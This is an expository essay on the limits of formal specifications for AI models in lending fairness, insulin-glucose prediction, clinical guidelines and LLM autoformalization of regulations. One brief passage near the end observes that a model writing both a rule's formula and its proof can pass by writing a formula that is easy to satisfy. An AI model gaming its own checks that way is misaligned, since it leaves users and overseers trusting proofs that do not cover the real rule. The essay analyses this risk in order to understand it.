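The figure of 0.8 comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978, which treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. FairSquare, a verifier from 2017, can prove such inequalities. Its inputs are the model and the probability of each type of applicant, so its proofs rest on an environment assumption about who applies. If a recession changes the mix of applicants, the ratio could fall below 0.8 even though the model has not changed and the proof contains no mistake.

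### Fairness definitions that conflict

Even with a perfect description of the applicants, no model may be able to satisfy every reasonable fairness formula at once. Suppose a model flags applicants who are likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in group B 20% would. These are the base rates. The bank wants the model to treat both groups alike in two ways:

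- **Precision** is 0.8, so 80% of the people it refuses would indeed have defaulted.
- **The miss rate** is 0.2, so it fails to flag 20% of the people who would default.

These numbers determine everything else. For 100 applicants from each group, they give:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would default and refused (80% of these) | 40 | 16 |
| Refused in total, at a precision of 0.8 | 50 | 20 |
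| Would repay but refused | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay in total | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A person in group A who would have repaid is therefore four times as likely to be refused as such a person in group B. The general formula, with base rate p, precision v and miss rate m, is:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If both groups have the same v and m but different values of p, their false-positive rates must also differ, unless the model approves everyone who would have repaid. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, during a debate about software that predicts reoffending.

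The approval rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 80% for group B. Their ratio of 0.625 would fail the four-fifths test. To lower the false-positive rate for group A to 5% at the same miss rate, the bank would have to refuse only 2.5 good payers per 100 applicants instead of 10. Precision for that group would then be 40/42.5, or 94%, which requires a better model for group A than the bank has. With its existing model, lowering the false-positive rate would normally mean accepting more people from group A who go on to default.

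A specification that demands equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates is thus impossible to satisfy for these applicants. The specification for the bank model that gave everyone a score of 700 had the opposite problem, because it was so weak that a useless model could satisfy it. Here formalisation exposes a conflict that the word "fair" conceals, as its supporters promise, but it doesn't determine which demand to give up. Equal precision makes a refusal mean the same thing in both groups, while equal false-positive rates protect good payers in group A, and people can reasonably disagree about which matters more.

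### Why "business necessity" is not a formula

Courts don't treat unequal rates alone as unlawful. Under Title VII, the US employment discrimination law, a disparate-impact case can have three stages. The person suing first shows that a practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even if that defence succeeds, the employer loses if it refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less effect on the group.

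The first stage comes closest to a formula, but its four-fifths test is only a rule of thumb. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, but one different decision would have removed or reversed the gap.

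The later stages are harder to formalise. The test for alternatives might be written as a requirement that no other model g is within one percentage point of the accuracy of f and has a smaller gap between groups. A solver could check this for a small, fixed family of models, but an alternative might be an interview or a training scheme instead of a model. Somebody must also justify the one percentage point and decide what accuracy means. If the model predicts supervisors' ratings and the supervisors are biased, a very accurate model will reproduce their bias. A court weighs these matters for a particular job after hearing evidence, and another employer with the same model and rates could get a different verdict.

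The law also changes over time. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its regulation on credit discrimination. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal it, so workers can still sue. A lender and an employer that both adopted the ratio of 0.8 in 2024 may now need different specifications, although their models and applicants have not changed.

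EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. "Necessary" raises the same difficulty as "business necessity", since it requires a comparison with everything else the company could have done. The groups covered also depend on the type of decision. EU directives prohibit discrimination based on race and sex in both employment and services such as lending, but discrimination based on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. National laws often go further. The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act sets no fairness formula or threshold, so a provider that wants a proof has to choose both and defend the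 choice under the older discrimination laws.

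## Why is medical knowledge hard to write as a specification?

Medical knowledge is largely about how bodies respond to treatment, and no official text sets that out the way tax law sets out how to calculate a tax. A model usually has to learn it from the records of patients whom doctors were already treating. Some of this knowledge can still be written as a formula, and the effect of insulin on blood glucose is one of the clearest cases.

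### More insulin must not raise the prediction

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. An artificial pancreas automates part of this. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump delivers insulin. Too much insulin can cause a coma or death, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

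Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether networks that make such predictions obey a basic fact of physiology:

for all x and x′ in D that differ only in one insulin dose, if that dose is larger in x′, then f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Here x contains the glucose readings and insulin doses from the past half hour, and f(x) is the predicted glucose an hour later. This is a monotonicity property, like the bank's rule about debt.

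Insulin lowers glucose, but a network can easily learn the opposite from its training data. People usually take a large dose just before a meal. The food soon raises their glucose, but the fall caused by the insulin shows only after one or two hours. The network receives the dose as an input but not the meal, because people record meals unreliably, so it can learn that glucose rises after a large dose. Kushner and colleagues left out sequences in which a meal came between the inputs and the predicted reading, but the problem remained.

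To find it, they linked two copies of the network, as a verifier does for the bank's debt property, and made one insulin dose up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. They then bounded the difference between the two predictions by range propagation, here using mixed-integer programming. The inputs covered glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre of blood; the usual target is 70 to 180) and doses of up to 5 units.

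| Model | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | More insulin never raises the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| Network with separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | Violated |
| The same network with constrained weights | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| Simple rule: glucose stays as it is | 56 | 58% | True, because the rule ignores insulin |

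In the worst cases, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The solver's first counterexamples used glucose patterns that patients seldom have, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the analysis on 10,800 sequences of real readings and found violations almost as large. One counterexample uses the readings of a trial participant whose glucose had fallen from 81 to a dangerously low 43. The second network predicted 181 an hour later, or 208 if one of the earlier doses had been 0.1 units larger. An algorithm that used this network's predictions to raise the person's glucose might therefore deliver more insulin.

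The constrained network avoids the problem by restricting the signs of its weights. Every weight that connects an insulin input to the first layer must be zero or negative, and every later weight must be zero or positive, so a larger dose can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. If a training step pushes a weight past its limit, the training program sets that weight to zero. The constrained network was almost as accurate as the basic network, with the same error and two percentage points fewer predictions within 20% of the true value.

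The property is still far from a full specification. A model that always predicts unchanged glucose would satisfy it, but a dosing algorithm using that model would have no basis for giving insulin. A stronger property could require each extra unit of insulin to lower the prediction by some minimum amount. But sensitivity to insulin differs between people and changes over time in the same person, so no single minimum would be right.

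### Glucose models since 2020

Later research found the same problem in larger models. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) found that in simulated patients, insulin delivery had a correlation of about 0.45 with later glucose, because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising. When the researchers varied the insulin themselves, the correlation was about −0.9. Building in some physiology doesn't always prevent this. *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models that combined physiological equations with a neural network still came to predict that insulin raises glucose.

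In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) trained a network with a penalty for disagreeing with a simple physiological equation. They used several weeks of records from each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. In one test, they added 2 units of insulin when glucose was at least 180 and checked whether predicted glucose fell or stayed the same. The table gives the median share of cases in which it did, and the median error of 30-minute predictions for the period with full insulin records.

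| Model | Correct direction after an added dose | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological equation alone | 100% | 18.9 |
| Network with the penalty | 85% | 16.2 |
| Same network without the penalty | 71% | 16.2 |
| Transformer | 41% | 16.0 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 11% | 15.8 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 1% | 17.5 |

The GRU had the lowest error, but its predictions moved in the wrong direction in most cases, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned what insulin does. The 85% comes from tests, whereas a verifier would report only that the property is violated. The result also depends on what "more insulin" means. The model has a separate input for insulin still active in the body from earlier doses, and when Zhang and colleagues raised this input alone, the prediction moved in the right direction in only 57% of cases. Anyone writing the property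 has to decide which inputs it covers.

Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025) returned to formal verification in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*. They built a model of an average patient from ten small networks, each standing in for one equation of a physiological model, and applied the two-copy check to each network. Two conformed fully. The others had violations too small to matter in practice, such as 0.02 mg/dL for blood glucose. To represent 394 real people, they then added a personal network for each, trained on that person's data. The check did not cover these personal networks, which also take the effect of insulin as an input, so the combined model's predictions could still move in the wrong direction.

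### When the formula misstates the physiology

In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) tried to specify more of what doctors know about glucose. They listed eight requirements, including some on the effects of meals, exercise and insulin, and trained a small network on simulated patients. Its error was 3 mg/dL, far below their limit of 12. But when they took the input ranges from the data and based the thresholds on the medical literature, the network violated every property they checked.

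They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. One property required predicted glucose to exceed 200 half an hour after a meal of a certain size. The verifier proved it when every reading in the past hour was exactly 180, but found a violation when the readings could range from 180 to 183.

The formulas may be partly responsible for the original failures. One requirement was that glucose starts to rise at a specific time after a meal. Its formula only requires at least one later predicted value to differ from the first, so a fall in glucose would also satisfy it. Another requirement was that insulin takes time to work. Its formula applies after any sufficiently large dose, and requires the last of six predicted values to lie between 70 and 180 and the first five to lie outside that range. A network that correctly predicted a steady,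 healthy glucose of 120 after such a dose would violate it. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that physicians are needed to choose the thresholds. Physicians are also needed to check what each formula means.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

More insulin lowers glucose whatever the prediction is for, but other medical properties are right for one use of a model and wrong for another. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example. A research project in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

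The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A developer who found the rule absurd might try to exclude it with a monotonicity property:

for all x and x′ that differ only in that x′ has asthma, f(x′) ≥ f(x)

Whether this is the right property depends on which risk f is meant to predict. Suppose the true risks for two otherwise identical patients are as follows (the figures are invented):

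| | Risk of death under the usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 12% |

The property is wrong for predicting deaths under the usual care. An insurer estimating its costs would want a model that gives 5% and 10%, and forcing the model to satisfy the property would make it less accurate. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

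The second column matters for deciding admission, and the property is right for that column. If a hospital used the first column and sent home everyone with a risk below 8%, it would send home the patient with asthma and admit the other patient.

Even the risk at home is not quite what an admission decision needs. A better quantity is the benefit of admission:

benefit(x) = risk if sent home − risk if admitted

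A patient with terminal cancer might have a high risk both at home and in hospital, and gain little from being admitted. Admission could harm some patients, since Caruana and colleagues point out that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Each patient is either admitted or sent home, so the records never contain both outcomes for the same person. Sending asthmatic patients home at random to measure the difference would be unethical.

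Like the explainable boosting machines in the earthquake study, Caruana and colleagues' own model has a separate term for each input, so an expert can delete the asthma term or change it to make asthma raise the predicted risk. A verifier could then prove the property. But the proof would establish only the direction of the effect, because the expert would have had to guess its size.

Requiring "all else equal" may also mean comparing a real patient with an impossible one. One of the model's 46 features is the patient's number of diseases, and if that number includes asthma, two patients cannot differ in asthma alone.

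Someone also has to suspect a problem before writing a property about it. Caruana and colleagues found that their model predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more intensive care. Researchers on the original project had not recognised either pattern. They had rejected neural networks, their most accurate models, because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. Proving that a network satisfied the asthma property would not have ruled out those other patterns.

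### What guideline languages check

Doctors' organisations publish much of their knowledge as guidelines, which recommend treatments for patients who meet certain conditions. Researchers have developed several formal languages so that computers can apply these recommendations. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these languages in a table, and all three have tools that check whether a rule is grammatically well formed.

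| Language | Typical use | Checks data types | Rules about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden Syntax | Short modules that trigger an action, such as an alert, when a condition holds | Yes | Limited |
| Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF) | Whole guidelines as flowcharts, with some checks for consistency | Partly | Yes |
| Clinical Quality Language (CQL) | Exact definitions of groups of patients and of gaps in their care | Yes | Yes |

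A data type check would catch a rule that compares a glucose reading with a date, but not one that starts treatment at 108 mg/dL when the guideline gives 180, because both numbers are valid glucose readings.

None of these languages checks whether a rule uses the right kind of evidence, but a system by Bouzinier and colleagues is designed to. Each input carries labels for its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method used to obtain it. The checker can then reject a rule that uses evidence about a whole gene to judge a single variant of that gene. They demonstrated the system on 5.6 million genetic variants, not on treatment decisions. It would probably accept the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, because medical history is a suitable kind of evidence for predicting that outcome. The rule is flawed because of how past treatment affected the outcomes.

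### When two guidelines apply to one patient

Clinical guidelines usually cover one disease, but many patients have several. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for contradictions between 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Different specialist societies had written the guidelines.

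1. A language model translated each recommendation about drugs into a condition and an action.
2. An expert compared 565 of these rules with the original text. About 80% were exactly right, and the researchers corrected the errors.
3. The SMT solver Z3 compared the rules in pairs to find those that could give incompatible advice to the same patient.

| Type of conflict | How the two conditions are related | Pairs found | Example |
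|---|---|---|---|
| Local | They overlap, but neither includes the other | 2,442 | Kidney disease and low blood pressure (below) |
| Implication | One includes the other | 115 | "Avoid" metformin if kidney function is below 45, but it is "contraindicated" below 30 |
| Intrinsic | They are identical | 37 | Continue or stop an SGLT2 inhibitor in patients on dialysis |

By these counts, 94% of the conflicts are local, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. By either figure, most conflicts arise only in patients who meet two conditions at once.

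Xie and Du's main example of a local conflict involves these two rules, where eGFR is a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood:

- **Rule A.** If the patient has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease with an eGFR from 30 to 45, recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor.
- **Rule B.** If the patient has low blood pressure with symptoms, SGLT2 inhibitors are contraindicated.

The solver first checks whether both conditions can hold together. They can, for example in a diabetic patient with kidney disease, an eGFR of 38 and dizziness from low blood pressure. It then checks whether each can hold without the other. Each can, so the conflict is local. The same patient with normal blood pressure meets only rule A's condition, and a dizzy patient with healthy kidneys meets only rule B's.

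If a hospital put both rules into the specification for a prescribing model, the model would have to both recommend the drug for the first patient and rule it out. No model could satisfy this specification, just as no model could satisfy all the fairness requirements in the previous section.

Many doctors would follow the contraindication. Rule B would then be an exception to rule A, which a language with explicit priorities, such as Catala, could express. The figure of 2,442 may therefore exaggerate how much the guidelines conflict. If each of ten contraindications overlapped with each of fifty recommendations, the solver would report 500 conflicts, but a single priority rule might resolve them all. The solver also counts a pair of conditions the same way whether thousands of patients have both or no one does.

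But a fixed priority would sometimes be wrong. Xie and Du describe the example as a clash between protecting the kidneys in the long term and keeping the patient safe now. A doctor might continue the SGLT2 inhibitor and reduce another drug that lowers blood pressure, an option that neither rule includes.

### What the rules leave out

Even with every conflict resolved, the specification would be incomplete, partly because medical rules have exceptions, many of them unwritten. A drop in kidney function normally calls for caution with a drug, but according to the kidney guidelines, an early, reversible drop is expected with SGLT2 inhibitors and is no reason to stop them. A formula for this exception must limit the size and duration of the drop, or it would also cover real kidney damage. Conditions can also be missing from the sentence that contains the advice. In 63 of the 111 translation errors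 that Xie and Du report, the translation lost a condition that was clear only from the context, such as a heading about type 2 diabetes.

Missing data cause a different problem, because the absence of a measurement can itself be informative. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. A property requiring the model to predict high risk at a heart rate of 0 would make medical sense but be wrong for these records. No patient in the data has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital connected the model to a monitor that reported a normal rate of 70, the model would have been trained on no similar patients, yet a verifier would treat 70 like any other number in the range.

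The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. A missing result therefore reflects a doctor's judgement, but would no longer do so if the hospital began testing everyone. The model and any proofs about it would stay the same, but their environment assumption would be false.

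**Patients' preferences** can make different decisions right for people with identical records. One patient with kidney disease and low blood pressure might accept some dizziness to delay dialysis by several years, while another might be more afraid of falling. A model is a function, so it has to give both the same answer unless its inputs include their preferences. Patients could state their preferences on a form, but they often develop them only after a doctor has explained the options.

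Patients' preferences also affect what counts as a good outcome. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals with unusually high readmission rates face financial penalties. They note that some very elderly patients die at home, either unexpectedly or by choice, and so are never readmitted. Under a specification that required only a low readmission rate, an unexpected death, a death at home by choice and a full recovery would count as equally good.

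Finally, the **evidence changes**. Xie and Du suggest that the contradictory advice about dialysis comes from different versions of the guidelines or different readings of the evidence. Suppose a hospital adopts the advice to stop SGLT2 inhibitors in patients on dialysis and proves that its model never recommends them to these patients. If new trials then show that the drugs help these patients, the proof will still be valid even though the model never recommends a treatment that would help them.

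## Can language models write the specification?

Writing rules as formulas by hand is slow, even when lawyers and programmers work together. A language model can produce a first version in seconds by translating natural-language rules into formal logic, which is called autoformalization. The idea comes from mathematics. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that people took nearly five years to put the proof of the four colour theorem into a form a computer could check.

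The central problem is checking whether a translation is right. Most regulations have no correct formal version to compare it with, which is why they need translating. Xie and Du knew how accurate their translated medical rules were only because an expert had compared every rule with the original text. That comparison is much of the work that autoformalization is supposed to save.

Software can reject a badly formed formula, but Weng and colleagues point out that a translation can pass this check and still be wrong. Proving that a program meets the translated specification doesn't show that the translation is right either. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, so a program that returned 100 for the list 3, 1, 4,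 1, 5 would also meet it. Huang and colleagues train models to write stricter specifications by running the program, altering its outputs and rewarding specifications that reject the altered ones. This assumes the program is correct, so a benefits office that wanted to check its calculator against the law couldn't use the calculator's own outputs as the standard.

### Translating the same sentence five times

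Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, get some evidence without a correct version to compare against. Their system, VERIMED, translates each requirement several times and treats disagreement between the translations as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. One requires the temperature of the dialysate, the fluid that carries away the waste, to be "within 33 to 40°C", which leaves open whether 33 and 40 themselves are allowed.

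1. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) translates the sentence five times, with a setting that makes its output vary.
2. The SMT solver Z3 compares the translations in pairs.
3. If two of them differ, the solver returns a machine state that one allows and the other forbids, such as a temperature of exactly 33°C.
4. The language model rewrites the sentence to settle that state, and the process repeats until all five translations agree.
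5. A person reviews the new wording.

To compare translations A and B, the solver looks for a solution to either of these formulas:

C ∧ A ∧ ¬B  or  C ∧ B ∧ ¬A

C contains background facts, for example that flow rates are never negative. If neither formula has a solution, A and B are equivalent. Suppose A is 33 < T < 40 and B is 33 ≤ T ≤ 40. The second formula then has two solutions, T = 33 and T = 40. The final wording adds "inclusive".

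VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, and each gave a single translation after rewriting. But a single translation can still be wrong. One of the original requirements has a pump deliver an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version allows only "exactly the set rate", which removes the option of a set volume. If the reviewer in step 5 missed this, the system would check a rule that the machine's designers never wrote.

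The method can also miss ambiguity. Hall and Eiers note that a language model tends to choose the most common reading of a sentence, and it may do so in all five translations. If "day" means a working day in a regulation, five translations that wrongly count weekends would still agree with each other.

Another check is the round trip, in which a model translates the formula back into English and then into a formula again, and a solver compares the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied it to Texas statutes on transport and on parks and wildlife. Rules that failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed, according to an automatic measure. A failure is therefore a useful warning, but a pass is weaker evidence. All 64 dialysis requirements passed, but if the first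 translation drops the words "during treatment", the English version made from it will lack them too, and the second formula will match the first. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) likewise cautions that round trips do not always reliably show whether the original translation was correct.

### What VERIMED's scores measure

Hall and Eiers also planted faults in requirements, for example by changing a limit or removing a condition. The solver distinguished 249 of the 256 altered requirements from the originals. In a second test they rewrote each of the 64 sentences to introduce a fault, and VERIMED detected 63 of the faults. Both tests relied on comparison with the original formula, which a faulty document doesn't supply. Checking the faulty documents for contradictions would have found nothing, since all 64 were still consistent. For example, the original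 rules require the system to disconnect the filter and sound an alarm when the dialysate falls below 33°C, and one altered version required the opposite without contradicting any other rule. The result is most relevant to a manufacturer that revises a specification it has already checked and wants to know what has changed.

VERIMED also looks for redundant requirements, ones already implied by the others, and it found two. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the line returning blood to the patient falls below a limit. Another requirement is that this pressure stay at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit at all times, so in the formulas the alarm condition can never occur. In a real machine a line can come loose and the pressure can fall, which is why the alarm exists. The translation treats a goal for the machine as something that is always true.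 Hall and Eiers consider redundancy a reason to review a requirement, not a final judgment on it. An engineer who deleted this one as redundant would remove the alarm.

Claude answered 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. The solver checked each answer against the formulas, and if an answer failed, Claude had up to five more attempts. The four runs differed in what Claude received after a failure.

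| Feedback after a failed answer | Correct at first attempt | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was rejected | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

Concrete counterexamples help a model to correct its answers, but "correct" means that the answer follows from the generated formulas, and the same model wrote both. If the translation stopped the anticoagulant pump when the document requires stopping the blood pump, an answer with the same mistake would pass, and the feedback would push Claude to change the right answer. The 98.5% therefore measures agreement with the translation. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the translation was faithful, and they advise against using the results in safety-critical applications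 without independent expert review.

### Correct decisions, incomplete checks

Measuring faithfulness requires people to judge each requirement separately. *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports such judgments for 345 real cases from one institution. In a letter of credit, a buyer's bank promises to pay the seller if the seller presents documents that meet stated conditions. For example, a shipping document might have to name a certain company and carry the words "freight prepaid".

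The researchers trained a small language model to translate such conditions into checks that an ordinary program runs on the documents. They compared it with simpler systems and with checks that experienced examiners had written by hand. They counted an examination as complete if the system judged every requirement correctly and reached the right decision.

| System | Correct final decision | Complete examination |
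|---|---|---|
| Accept every case | 81% | 0% |
| Language model judges the documents directly | 71% | 0% |
| Language model looks up facts with a tool | 26% | 0% |
| Translation by the same model, without training | 40% | 26% |
| Translation by the trained model | 57% | 47% |
| Checks written by hand | 79% | 68% |

Accepting every case scores highest on decisions because 281 of the 345 cases were compliant. The model that judged documents directly scores well for the same reason, but it accepted 58 of the 64 cases that the bank should have refused. Both score higher than the trained model in the first column, although neither examined any case completely.

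A correct refusal can also hide mistakes. Under the international rules for these transactions, a bank that refuses has to list every discrepancy in a single notice and can't later rely on any it left out. The trained model correctly refused 48 cases but identified only 39 of the 86 discrepancies in the data, so at least nine of its refusals were based entirely on other failed checks.

The checks written by hand found only 49 of the 86 discrepancies. The formal language had only six operations, one of which tested whether a field contained certain words. A test for "freight prepaid" would also pass "freight prepaid to Busan only". A better translator can't close this part of the specification gap, because the language can't express what the examiner checks. Choi and colleagues conclude that the system can't run on its own. They suggest sending each rejection to an examiner with the evidence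 behind it, although this wouldn't reveal the 238 requirements that the trained model failed to check.

### Tax law and clinical guidelines

Tax law seems an easier case because lawyers and programmers have already translated some of it by hand into Catala, a programming language for statutes. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) used 591 of these translations of French provisions to train and test language models. The best model produced grammatically valid code for 93% of the test provisions. The other scores measured how closely the code resembled the human version, and the researchers did not run the code to check whether it calculated the right amounts.

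Resemblance to a human-written version is a poor substitute for that test. One generated rule lost points for ending "on or before 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May", although the two are equivalent. In another example, a housing benefit rule for mainland France should have ended on 30 September 2023, but the generated code kept it in force until 31 December. Almost all the text matched, yet a program using it would apply an outdated amount for three months. Some of the wrong dates arose because the legal text given to the model didn't contain the date, so the model made one up. The model also left out an exception introduced by "except" in one case. Pietromatera and Holzenberger don't recommend using such code as it stands, but they think it could save time for the lawyer and programmer who work on a translation together.

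*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a medical system that translates information about the patient as well as the guidelines. One language model turns guidelines into conditions and exclusions, and another turns a conversation into a list of facts. A conventional program then matches the two, marking each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown.

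The distinction between "contradicted" and "unknown" matters for patients. In the paper's constructed example, a man has chest tightness and a sore calf after a 13-hour flight, and a first blood test for heart damage is normal. The test doesn't contradict the signs of a blood clot in the lung, so the guideline on clots still applies. A model that looks only for the most likely explanation might send him home.

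On one set of health questions, VerClin scored 74.4, against 69.9 for a model given the five most relevant guideline passages. On a second set it led by 50.4 to 45.7, and on a third the two tied. These scores somewhat overstate VerClin's performance, because the researchers had corrected its rules using failures on the same benchmarks. They also did not evaluate errors in the generated rules. VerClin uses logic only to match guidelines. Further language models then decide which of the matched guidelines suit the patient, and another writes the reply. Nothing checks that reply, so it could omit the advice of a correctly matched guideline.

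### Amazon's 99%

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already sells this kind of checking. Its Automated Reasoning checks use formal logic to compare a language model's answers with a policy that the customer defines. When the service became generally available, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), which recommends the service for finance, healthcare and legal services.

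The figure is Amazon's own, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also measures how many correct responses the checker detects, and a checker that accepted everything would detect them all, just as accepting every letter of credit gave the best decisions in the study by Choi and colleagues. A hospital or bank would need to know how many wrong answers get through under its own policy, and whether the formal policy matches the written one. AWS wrote in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. According to AWS's documentation, the service returns findings rather than blocking bad answers, and the customer's application decides what to do with those findings.

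Other systems do block actions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates 88 written rules for a medical-records AI agent into Cedar, a language for stating who may do what. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the 88 by hand, and the automatic version covers more. A checker flags rules that can never apply and rules that conflict. But GPT-5.2 drafted the 88 rules, and text from a language model may be easier to translate than a hospital's real policies, which have gaps and unexplained abbreviations.

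### When proofs become cheap

For most of the history of formal verification, the proof took most of the effort, but that is changing fast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody can read that much, but Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

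KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for proofs of this kind. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid? Computers can answer the last three, but the first needs people who understand the subject.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people could be confident that the formal statement matched the intended one. The hypothesis fits on one line: every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal version in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, well before the proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts had vetted this version and that two independent tools confirmed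 that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have adjusted the statement to make it easier to prove.

A benefits rule has none of these advantages. It may take up dozens of articles, it changes from year to year, and experts usually haven't agreed on a formal version before someone tries to prove something about it. If the same model writes the formula and proves that a program satisfies it, the model can succeed by writing a formula that is easy to satisfy.

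*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a related mismatch in mathematics, showing that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the English version. A mathematician can accept this, because a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough, whatever the English version contains. In law, the English text is the rule, so if a formal version departs from it, any proof is about a different rule. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical writing in every case. This rules out a translator that is guaranteed to be correct for every text, but people can still check whether a translation of a particular text is good.

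Software engineers have already changed what they attempt because proofs have become easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people used to ask how to prove something and now ask what there is to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that the head of Anthropic's coding tool had Claude translate a software package into formal languages and got 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the Riemann proof supports it because computers checked everything except the statement.

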